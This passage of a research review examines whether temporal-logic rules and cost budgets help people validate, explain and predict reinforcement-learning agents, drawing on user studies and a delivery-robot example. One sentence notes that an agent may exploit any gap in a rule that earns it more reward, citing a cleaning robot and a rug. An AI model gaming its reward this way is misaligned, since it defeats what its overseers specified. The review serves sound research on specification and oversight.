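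The experiments also differed in other ways. In the first, a participant who knew that a specification was invalid could still lose the mark by choosing the wrong reason. The second excluded people who gave up, which probably raised its average, but its specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49. No simple correction accounts for all these differences. Both results are poor in practice, since even at 65% a reviewer misjudges about one rule in three.

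### Better results with easier tasks

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who had learned linear temporal logic. The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The main results come from 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had encountered the logic before, and 11 students from a later year. When asked to explain a formula in English, these groups gave wrong answers 23%, 15% and 24% of the time. When asked to write a formula for an English sentence, they were wrong 47%, 28% and 47% of the time. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always".

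Some mistakes were subtle enough that even researchers made them. One task was to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". The formula "eventually (red, and from the next step on never red)" is wrong because it only requires a last red state, so the light can also be on in any number of earlier states. Twelve students in the first group, three in the later one and two formal methods researchers made this kind of mistake.

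Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. But they also found a sign of the same bias, since participants had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with sequences that satisfied it.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, shows how much training matters for this task. Students who learned only from a textbook misjudged 27% of the sequences. Two classes with more thorough teaching misjudged 2% and 3%, and participants recruited through a research symposium on the logic misjudged 8%. Writing formulas remained hard for everyone, with error rates of 66% for the textbook-only students, 21% and 25% for the two classes, and 34% for the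 symposium group. The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little.

The layout of a formula may also help people check it. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) splits long formulas into levels. One of its tasks is to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. An ordinary formula lists every pick-up and delivery side by side, with further conditions to fix the order. In the hierarchical version, the top level gives only the order of the three stages, and the level below defines each stage.

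Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with a background in science or engineering, introduced them to the logic, and asked them to match each formula with one of four English descriptions. People chose correctly for 86.3% of the hierarchical formulas and 65.0% of the ordinary ones. They also answered faster on the hierarchical formulas, taking 47.1 seconds on average compared with 78.3.

These figures overstate how well people understand both formats, because Luo and Liu excluded the five participants with low scores, reasoning that they did not understand the logic. A building manager might well have scored as low. The comparison between formats is more informative, since the same people saw both. But each person answered only four questions per format, and the two versions of a task were not exactly equivalent, so part of the difference may come from the content of the formulas rather than their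 format.

| Participants | Task | Chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues: 62, public and specialists | Does every permitted plan win? | 33% | 45% |
| Hurley and colleagues: 55, mostly public | Does every permitted path win? | 50% | 65% |
| Greenman and colleagues' follow-up: beginners | Does this sequence satisfy the formula? | 50% | 73% |
| Same study: trained students | Same | 50% | 97–98% |
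| Same study: symposium group | Same | 50% | 92% |
| Luo and Liu: 20, ordinary formulas | Which description fits the formula? | 25% | 65% |
| Luo and Liu: same people, hierarchical formulas | Same | 25% | 86% |

### One path or every path

The participants in the lower rows had more relevant training or passed a stricter selection, but they also had an easier task. To decide whether one sequence satisfies a formula, a person can check each condition step by step until the sequence ends. Longer sequences take more work.

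Judging a rule means judging every sequence it permits. If a player can move in four directions or stay put, there are 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sequences of 30 moves. Nobody can check them one at a time, so people have to reason about them in groups or search for an exception. However many good examples they find, one exception is enough to prove the rule bad. For example, someone might imagine the delivery robot scanning its parcel and carrying it down the corridor to the desk. That trip obeys the rule and pleases the manager, but imagining it doesn't show that the robot could also obey the rule and leave the parcel behind.

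Siu and colleagues argue that judging the whole rule is still the realistic task, because an operator is more likely to check a robot's rules before using the robot than to compare many individual trips with those rules.

A computer could have solved these games, because winning has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues chose such a goal so that every question would have a correct answer, and they treat it as a stand-in for wishes that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They expect people to do worse with such wishes. That is plausible, although a manager who knows the building may think of problems that would never occur to a stranger looking at a grid.

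### Rules in ordinary language

English text did not help participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, and more recent studies also suggest that ordinary language solves only part of the problem.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gives some of the more encouraging evidence. The study tested ASQ-IT, a tool that turns people's descriptions of behaviour they want to see from an agent into temporal logic queries. People with no training in logic could form these queries and understand the results. But some did not understand the part of a query that constrained what the agent did between the start and the end, and they mostly ignored it. In one question, all the answers fitted the start and the end, so people could only identify the correct one by using the constraint.

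*From Law to Gherkin* (2025) used language models to turn food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a format of nearly plain English sentences built around "given", "when" and "then". People with a background in software engineering rated the results, because judging Gherkin takes skills that food-safety experts may lack. The researchers were available to explain the regulations to them. So even in a format close to English, the people who could judge a rule's form lacked expertise in its subject. The researchers also warn that participants may not have fully considered the consequences of the rules they rated, although validating a rule means checking its consequences.

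People have trouble writing constraints in ordinary language as well as reading them. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people described how objects should be arranged in a box. They specified things they did not intend when they used a formal language, even though its statements could be translated into English. When they used their own words, they often left out requirements and used terms inconsistently. Some wrote, for example, that objects of one kind were "clustering" around a corner. A reader can check such a sentence only after deciding how close together a cluster has to be.

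A language model can also explain an existing formula in English. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret formulas with and without such explanations, then used the experience to improve their instructions to the model. Each explanation is another translation that somebody has to check, and a reader who needs it will have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

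### Experts and the habit of looking for exceptions

Siu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the specialists' poor results. Experts in formal methods seldom validate specifications by hand. They usually work at a higher level, for example on software that learns specifications from data, so the experiment tested them on a skill they may never have practised.

This is a fair defence of the experts, but it does not support the claim that formulas are interpretable. If people who work with the logic need special practice before they can check a short rule, the building manager will need it too. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies that support this point. In these studies of another formal language, Z, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

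Both research groups therefore suggest training people to look for ways a system could obey a rule and still do something wrong. Auditors, lawyers and compliance officers do similar work, and Hurley and colleagues wonder whether they would outperform formal methods experts. One of their participants did this independently by imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and asking whether the rule would stop it. This approach is sensible because a reinforcement learning agent may find any gap that earns it more reward, as the cleaning robot did with its rug.

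### Judging examples instead of rules

Siu and colleagues also propose changing the task so that people choose among several specifications instead of approving or rejecting one, which might counteract the bias towards approval. People could also see example runs next to each rule.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas in a tool called PICK. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a rule in English, and a language model proposes several formulas for it.
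2. The software takes two of the formulas and finds a sequence that satisfies one and breaks the other.
3. The user decides whether that sequence fits what they meant.
4. The software uses the answers to eliminate formulas, and repeats the process until one or none is left.

For the light that should come on exactly once, one candidate might be the tempting formula from before, and another might also require the light to stay off until its only flash. The sequence "on, off, on, off", after which the light stays off, satisfies the first formula and violates the second. The user can see that the light came on twice and rejects the sequence, which counts against the first formula without the user having to read it.

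With the tool, users judge a few individual sequences, the task at which people did better, instead of judging all the permitted sequences at once. Prasad and colleagues report that it works significantly better than showing users the formulas, and that it helps to catch when none of the candidates is right. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), describes a test on people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic. The median number of sequences they had to classify ranged from 8 to 13, with three to nine candidate formulas.

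Roy and Huang's method likewise asks the owner of a delivery robot to judge examples. Such methods expose differences between candidate formulas well, but they can miss a fault that all the candidates share. If the owner asks for a robot that scans the parcel and then goes to the desk, every formula the language model proposes may allow the robot to leave the parcel at the scanner and go to the desk without it. Comparing the formulas would not single out that trip, because they all allow it.

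Hurley and colleagues suggest having software use the robustness score from signal temporal logic to generate varied examples that only just satisfy a rule. These would show the manager how close the robot may go to the staff area, but not necessarily the abandoned parcel. Robustness measures only quantities in the formula, and the parcel's final position is not one of them. The manager would be more likely to notice the problem in a simulation of the whole trip that also showed where the parcel ended up.

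## Whether constraints help people explain and predict behaviour

Even if a rule captures exactly what the building manager wants, it may not help the people who share a corridor with the robot. They are likely to ask what the robot will never do, what it is doing now, why it did one thing rather than another, and what would make it act differently. In his survey of more than 250 papers on explaining agents, Saulières separates explanations of a whole policy, of a sequence of steps and of a single action. The first question concerns the whole policy, the second a sequence, and the last two usually a single action. A constraint may help answer one of these questions but not the others.

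### What the agent will never do

Only a hard constraint lets people rule out a behaviour with certainty. If a filter keeps a robot out of the staff area and its map is correct, people who work there can be sure the robot will not drive past their desks. A mathematical proof about a trained network supports the same kind of prediction for the inputs it covers.

A budget supports a weaker statement. Costs are never negative, so if the average cost per episode is at most d, then

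$$P(\text{cost of an episode} \ge c) \le \frac{d}{c}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, a budget of 0.2 crossings per trip means that at most one trip in five can include a crossing. With the usual benchmark budget of 25, at most one episode in eight can have a cost of 200 or more. Both limits assume that the trained agent meets its budget, and neither can be used to predict whether the next trip will include a crossing.

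People could easily mistake a budget for a guarantee. If the manager tells staff that the robot "has a limit on entering the staff area", some will probably conclude that it never enters. Researchers who call average-cost limits "hard" encourage the same mistake. A notice that the robot crosses the area on up to one trip in five would be clearer, because people can compare that frequency with what they see.

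### What the agent is doing now

Showing people an automaton's current stage can help them explain and predict an agent's behaviour. For example, a delivery robot's screen could show "Parcel scanned. Next: desk. Avoiding: staff area." With policy orchestration, the screen could show whether the reward-seeking policy or the constrained one is in control.

The stage describes only progress through the formula. It stays the same whether the robot is rolling towards the desk, waiting for somebody to pass or stuck behind a chair. If the robot leaves its parcel beside the scanner, the screen will still show "Parcel scanned".

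Without such a display, people have to work out what an agent is doing from its movements. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studies how well people can infer how an agent learns. Online participants watched six videos of a "robot" learning two tasks. In one, the robot moved around a grid of 64 cells with two patches of dirt, each of which earned it extra reward and disappeared once visited. The researchers added the patches as visible milestones to help observers, which suggests that they did not expect movement alone to be informative enough. Displaying an automaton's stages could provide milestones in tasks that have no visible ones.

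### Why this action rather than another

If a filter replaced the action, the override log contains the reason. Otherwise, somebody has to compare what the agent did with what it could have done. Krarup and colleagues developed a systematic way to do this for planning software in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). The constraint in their method is a way for the user to ask a question:

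1. The software produces a plan that includes action A.
2. The user asks, "Why A rather than B?"
3. The software turns the question into a constraint that enforces B and adds it to its model of the task.
4. It computes a new plan and checks that this plan is also valid in the original model.
5. The user compares the two plans and can ask another question, which adds a further constraint.

Suppose the delivery robot has parcels for desks A and B, and its charge must not fall below 20%. The charger is beside desk A. The robot goes to A first, and the manager asks why it did not start with B.

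| What the software imposes | Best plan | Time | Lowest charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | A, recharge, B | 9 minutes | 24% |
| B before A | recharge, B, A | 12 minutes | 22% |
| B before A, without the battery rule | B, A | 8 minutes | 16% |

Starting with B would take three minutes longer, because the robot would have to visit the charger, go to B and then come back to A. The last row goes beyond the question by also removing a rule. If the robot were allowed to run its battery down to 16%, it could start with B and finish in eight minutes. The manager now knows what the robot gained by starting with A and which rule made starting with B slower.

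Krarup and colleagues assume the user already knows the model and the plan. A manager might know both, but a visitor who meets the robot in a doorway would first need to learn about the parcels, the charger and the battery rule.

It is harder to make this comparison for a deep reinforcement learning agent, which usually has no model from which to compute a new plan. An engineer could approximate it in three ways:

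- *Force action B once* in a simulator, then let the trained policy continue. This is quick, but the policy may act badly in situations that it normally avoids.
- *Train another agent* under a constraint that enforces B. This can show how well B could turn out, but it takes much longer, and a poor result may only mean that training failed.
- *Read the estimated returns* of A and B from the agent's network, if it has learned such estimates. This takes no extra training, but the estimate for B may be unreliable if the agent has rarely tried it.

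Even a perfect comparison of the options sometimes fails to explain a choice. Suppose the robot with a budget of 0.2 crossings takes the short route, and a member of staff asks why it did not go round. Both routes are worth the same once the penalty is included, so the robot chose between them at random. The budget explains why it crosses on about one trip in five, but there is no further reason why it crossed on this one.

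Hard constraints have a similar problem. A rule that forbids B fully answers "why not B?", but if the rule permits both A and B, the answer depends on the reward and on what the network has learned. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022), an autonomous-driving practitioner describes a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that a collision is impossible or has ignored the pedestrian. The driver could not tell which from a rule against collisions, because the rule would be the same in both cases and the car might not have broken it in either.

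### What would change the agent's behaviour

People can answer one version of this question with a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much reward the agent would gain from a slightly larger budget. But it doesn't show how the agent would use the extra budget. At the fork, the agent could only use it to cross more often, whereas an agent with hundreds of possible routes could use it in many ways.

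The multiplier is also useful only to someone who can change the budget. A bystander is more likely to ask whether the robot would have taken the short route if the staff area had been empty. If the rule applies only when people are present, a reader can tell that the robot would have been allowed to cross, but not whether it would have crossed. To find out, someone has to change the situation and run the policy again.

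Wu and colleagues' system, LangXRL, lets users do this. It calculates how an agent's decision would change if the agent had not observed a particular object, and states the result in a sentence. Users can also edit the agent's observations and see how its behaviour changes. In interviews before the study, ten practitioners described their problems with existing explanations. One had found explanations such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B" useless. Another described a car that kept colliding with others in roundabouts. Explanations showed that the car treated a roundabout as an intersection and could not find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts.

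Wu and colleagues then tested LangXRL on seven developers and seven end users. The developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations than with a baseline explanation method. In tasks where people worked with an agent, LangXRL raised performance by 25.1% in driving and 16.9% in the video game StarCraft II. With only seven people in each group, one or two could have strongly affected the averages. The study did not test constraints, but its results suggest that people benefit from seeing what would change a decision, which a written rule often can't show them. Saulières notes that such explanations remain under-represented in research on reinforcement learning.

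Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, trace a language model's bad answers back to the human preferences it was trained on. Their program represents the bad answer and each training comparison as lists of numbers, then looks for a set of nearby comparisons whose weighted average matches the bad answer as closely as possible. A second program reduces the influence of those comparisons on the reward model and fine-tunes the language model again, while keeping its good answers close to what they were. They report that this improves the model. The method shows a developer which data to change, but it would not show a user how to get a better answer now.

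### Rules and causes inferred from a trained policy

A constraint specifies how an agent should behave. Other methods infer a descriptive rule from the behaviour of a trained agent. Such a rule can reveal habits that nobody specified, but it is only a hypothesis, and nothing makes the agent follow it.

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, infer formulas in temporal logic. Each formula combines a task the agent eventually completes with a constraint it always respects. The search works as follows:

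1. The program builds a random formula from a list of propositions, such as "the blue player is at the red flag".
2. It trains a new agent to satisfy the formula, using an automaton reward like the one in the hot dog study.
3. It compares the new agent's action probabilities with those of the agent it is trying to explain.
4. It makes small changes to the formula, such as negating a proposition or moving it from the task to the constraint, and trains an agent for each version. It continues from the best match until it finds no further improvement.

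The comparison uses a weighted form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions:

$$D(\phi) = \sum_s w_s \sum_a \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here π is the agent to explain, $\pi_\phi$ is the agent trained on formula φ, and the weight $w_s$ is larger in states where π strongly prefers an action. If the two agents behave identically, D is zero.

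Yuasa and colleagues tested the method on agents they had trained on known formulas. In capture the flag, with 640 possible formulas, two of ten searches found the right one, after trying about 52 and 65 formulas. In a parking task with 96 possible formulas, three of eight searches succeeded. In both tasks the right formula had the lowest divergence, so keeping the best result from all the searches gave the correct answer.

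However, some wrong formulas had divergences close to that of the right one. In capture the flag, the right formula had a divergence of 0.00000008, and the runner-up had 0.00000015. The runner-up required the agent only to leave the blue territory, not to reach the red flag. A reader given that formula would have misunderstood the aim of the game, even though the agent trained on it behaved almost identically in the sampled states. Two of the parking searches produced a formula in which the car eventually meets the other vehicle. Yuasa and colleagues interpret this as describing occasional collisions, but a reader could take it for the car's goal.

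The test was also easier than explaining an ordinary agent, because the candidates always included a correct formula. An agent trained on a hand-made reward may not follow any short formula. Yuasa and colleagues did not test the formulas on people, who would face the difficulties described in the previous section.

Wang, Qian and Boyle (2024), in *Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Formal Interpretability*, look for causes instead of rules. Their method, AWaVO, treats a constrained Markov decision process as an inference problem. It infers which actions are probable, given that the resulting path earns a high reward and respects the constraints. To do this, it searches for a distribution of actions that is close to the ideal one in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Training alternates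 between improving the reward and reducing the costs, as in CRPO.

The paper uses "interpretability" in three senses. Two concern whether training converges on the best policy and how fast. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The result helps an engineer plan a training run but does not explain any decision.

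The third sense concerns decisions. They flew a real quadrotor drone among obstacles and in wind, and calculated how much an outside factor L, such as wind, affected its path τ. The formula is

$$p(\tau \mid L) = \frac{p(\tau \mid D)}{p(L \mid D)},$$

where D is the training data. The usual definition of a conditional probability has the probability of the path and the wind occurring together on top, while this formula has the probability of the path alone. If a path has a probability of 0.5 and strong wind 0.2, the result is 2.5, which cannot be a probability. The formula is valid only if the path never occurs without the wind.

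Even a correct value of p(τ | L) would not measure how much L influences τ. If the drone takes the same path 90% of the time in wind and 90% of the time in still air, p(τ | L) is 0.9 even though the wind makes no difference. An explanation would have to compare the two cases, as contrastive explanation does. Wang, Qian and Boyle list the lack of validation with people as one of the method's limitations.

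The AWaVO paper contrasts its method with earlier work by Kenny, Tucker and Shah, whose agents make decisions using human-friendly prototypes, meaning representative examples. It accepts that such explanations are user-friendly, but objects that they give no guarantees about training. For the building manager, an understandable reason for a turn would matter more than a convergence rate.

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) inferred rules for individual neurons and tested them on people. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to describe when it responds, using terms such as the car's speed or its distance from the centre of the lane. In one driving network, the trees helped the researchers predict which removals would change the car's behaviour. They guessed from the trees that three of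 the eight neurons mattered little. Removing any one of these three left the driving score at 0.97 or higher, whereas removing any of the other five reduced it to 0.29 or less.

In the test, ten people saw the view from the car's camera, together with conditions from the trees under the heading "In the mind of the robot". They had to choose between a steering angle to the left and one to the right, or answer that they were not sure.

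| Type of network | Correct steering angle | Did not call the conditions unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse "neural circuit policy" | 64.8% | 97.1% |
| Other networks | 60.3% | 81.4% |

Wang, Xiao and colleagues conclude that the conditions were useful, because accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing. But nobody saw the camera image without the conditions, and seeing a bend in the road may be enough to guess which way a car will steer. The conditions were also unreliable, since only 52% to 62% of those the program inferred from the driving networks' neurons matched the car's actual state.

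The last column shows that people's opinions of the conditions are a poor substitute for testing whether they can use them. People hardly ever called the conditions for the sparse network unhelpful, yet they chose the wrong angle or gave no answer in about a third of cases. Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe the study as minimal, and its networks had learned to drive from recorded examples instead of by reinforcement learning.

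### Whether a rule improves prediction

A defender of constraints can reply that people don't need a full explanation to benefit from a rule, because knowing what an agent will not do makes its behaviour easier to predict. The delivery robot example shows when this is true. The table gives the chance of correctly predicting the robot's route at the fork.

| Robot | Newcomer who knows only the rule, if any | Observer who has watched many trips |
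|---|---|---|
| No constraint, always takes the short route | 50% | 100% |
| Budget of 0.2 crossings per trip | 80% | 80% |
| Filter that forbids crossings | 100% | 100% |

Both constraints help the newcomer, who would otherwise have to guess the robot's route. The filter doesn't help the observer, because a robot that always takes the short route is as predictable as one that never does. The budget makes the robot harder for the observer to predict, because the robot chooses its route at random at the fork.

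The fork is also an unusually favourable case, because forbidding one of two routes leaves only one. With five possible moves, forbidding one raises the chance of a correct guess only from 20% to 25%. Even that gain disappears if people would not have expected the forbidden move anyway. For instance, a rule against driving into walls probably doesn't help them predict where a robot will go.

Experiments that directly compare how well laypeople predict agents with and without constraints are hard to find. *xSRL* (2024) comes closest. Its 270 participants, some of them university students and others recruited online, watched an agent that had to reach a goal safely. They saw it succeed normally, fail when an attacker interfered, and succeed under attack after the researchers added a safety mechanism. For the attacked agent with and without this mechanism, they answered questions about which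 action it would probably take, why it chose that action and whether it would reach the goal safely.

This design can show whether people expect the safety mechanism to work, but it cannot isolate what they gain from knowing the rule. All participants heard an explanation of the safety constraints at the start. They had already watched the protected agent succeed under attack, so they could have predicted its success from the video alone.

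Software may be able to do some of the predicting for people. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies programs that forecast an agent's actions several steps ahead, so that someone could stop it before it acts unsafely. The paper also cites evidence that people work better with more predictable agents, particularly in real time. Staff could learn from a forecast, but not from a budget, that the robot is about to turn into their area.

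A direct test of the constraint would need four groups of participants. Two groups would watch a constrained agent and two an unconstrained one, and in each pair only one group would read the constraint. All four groups would then predict the agent's choices in new situations. Comparing the two groups that watched the constrained agent would show how reading the constraint affects predictions. Comparing the two groups that did not read it would show whether the constraint itself makes behaviour easier to predict. If some participants read a budget and others a hard constraint, the experiment could also show how many people mistake a limit on an average for a guarantee.
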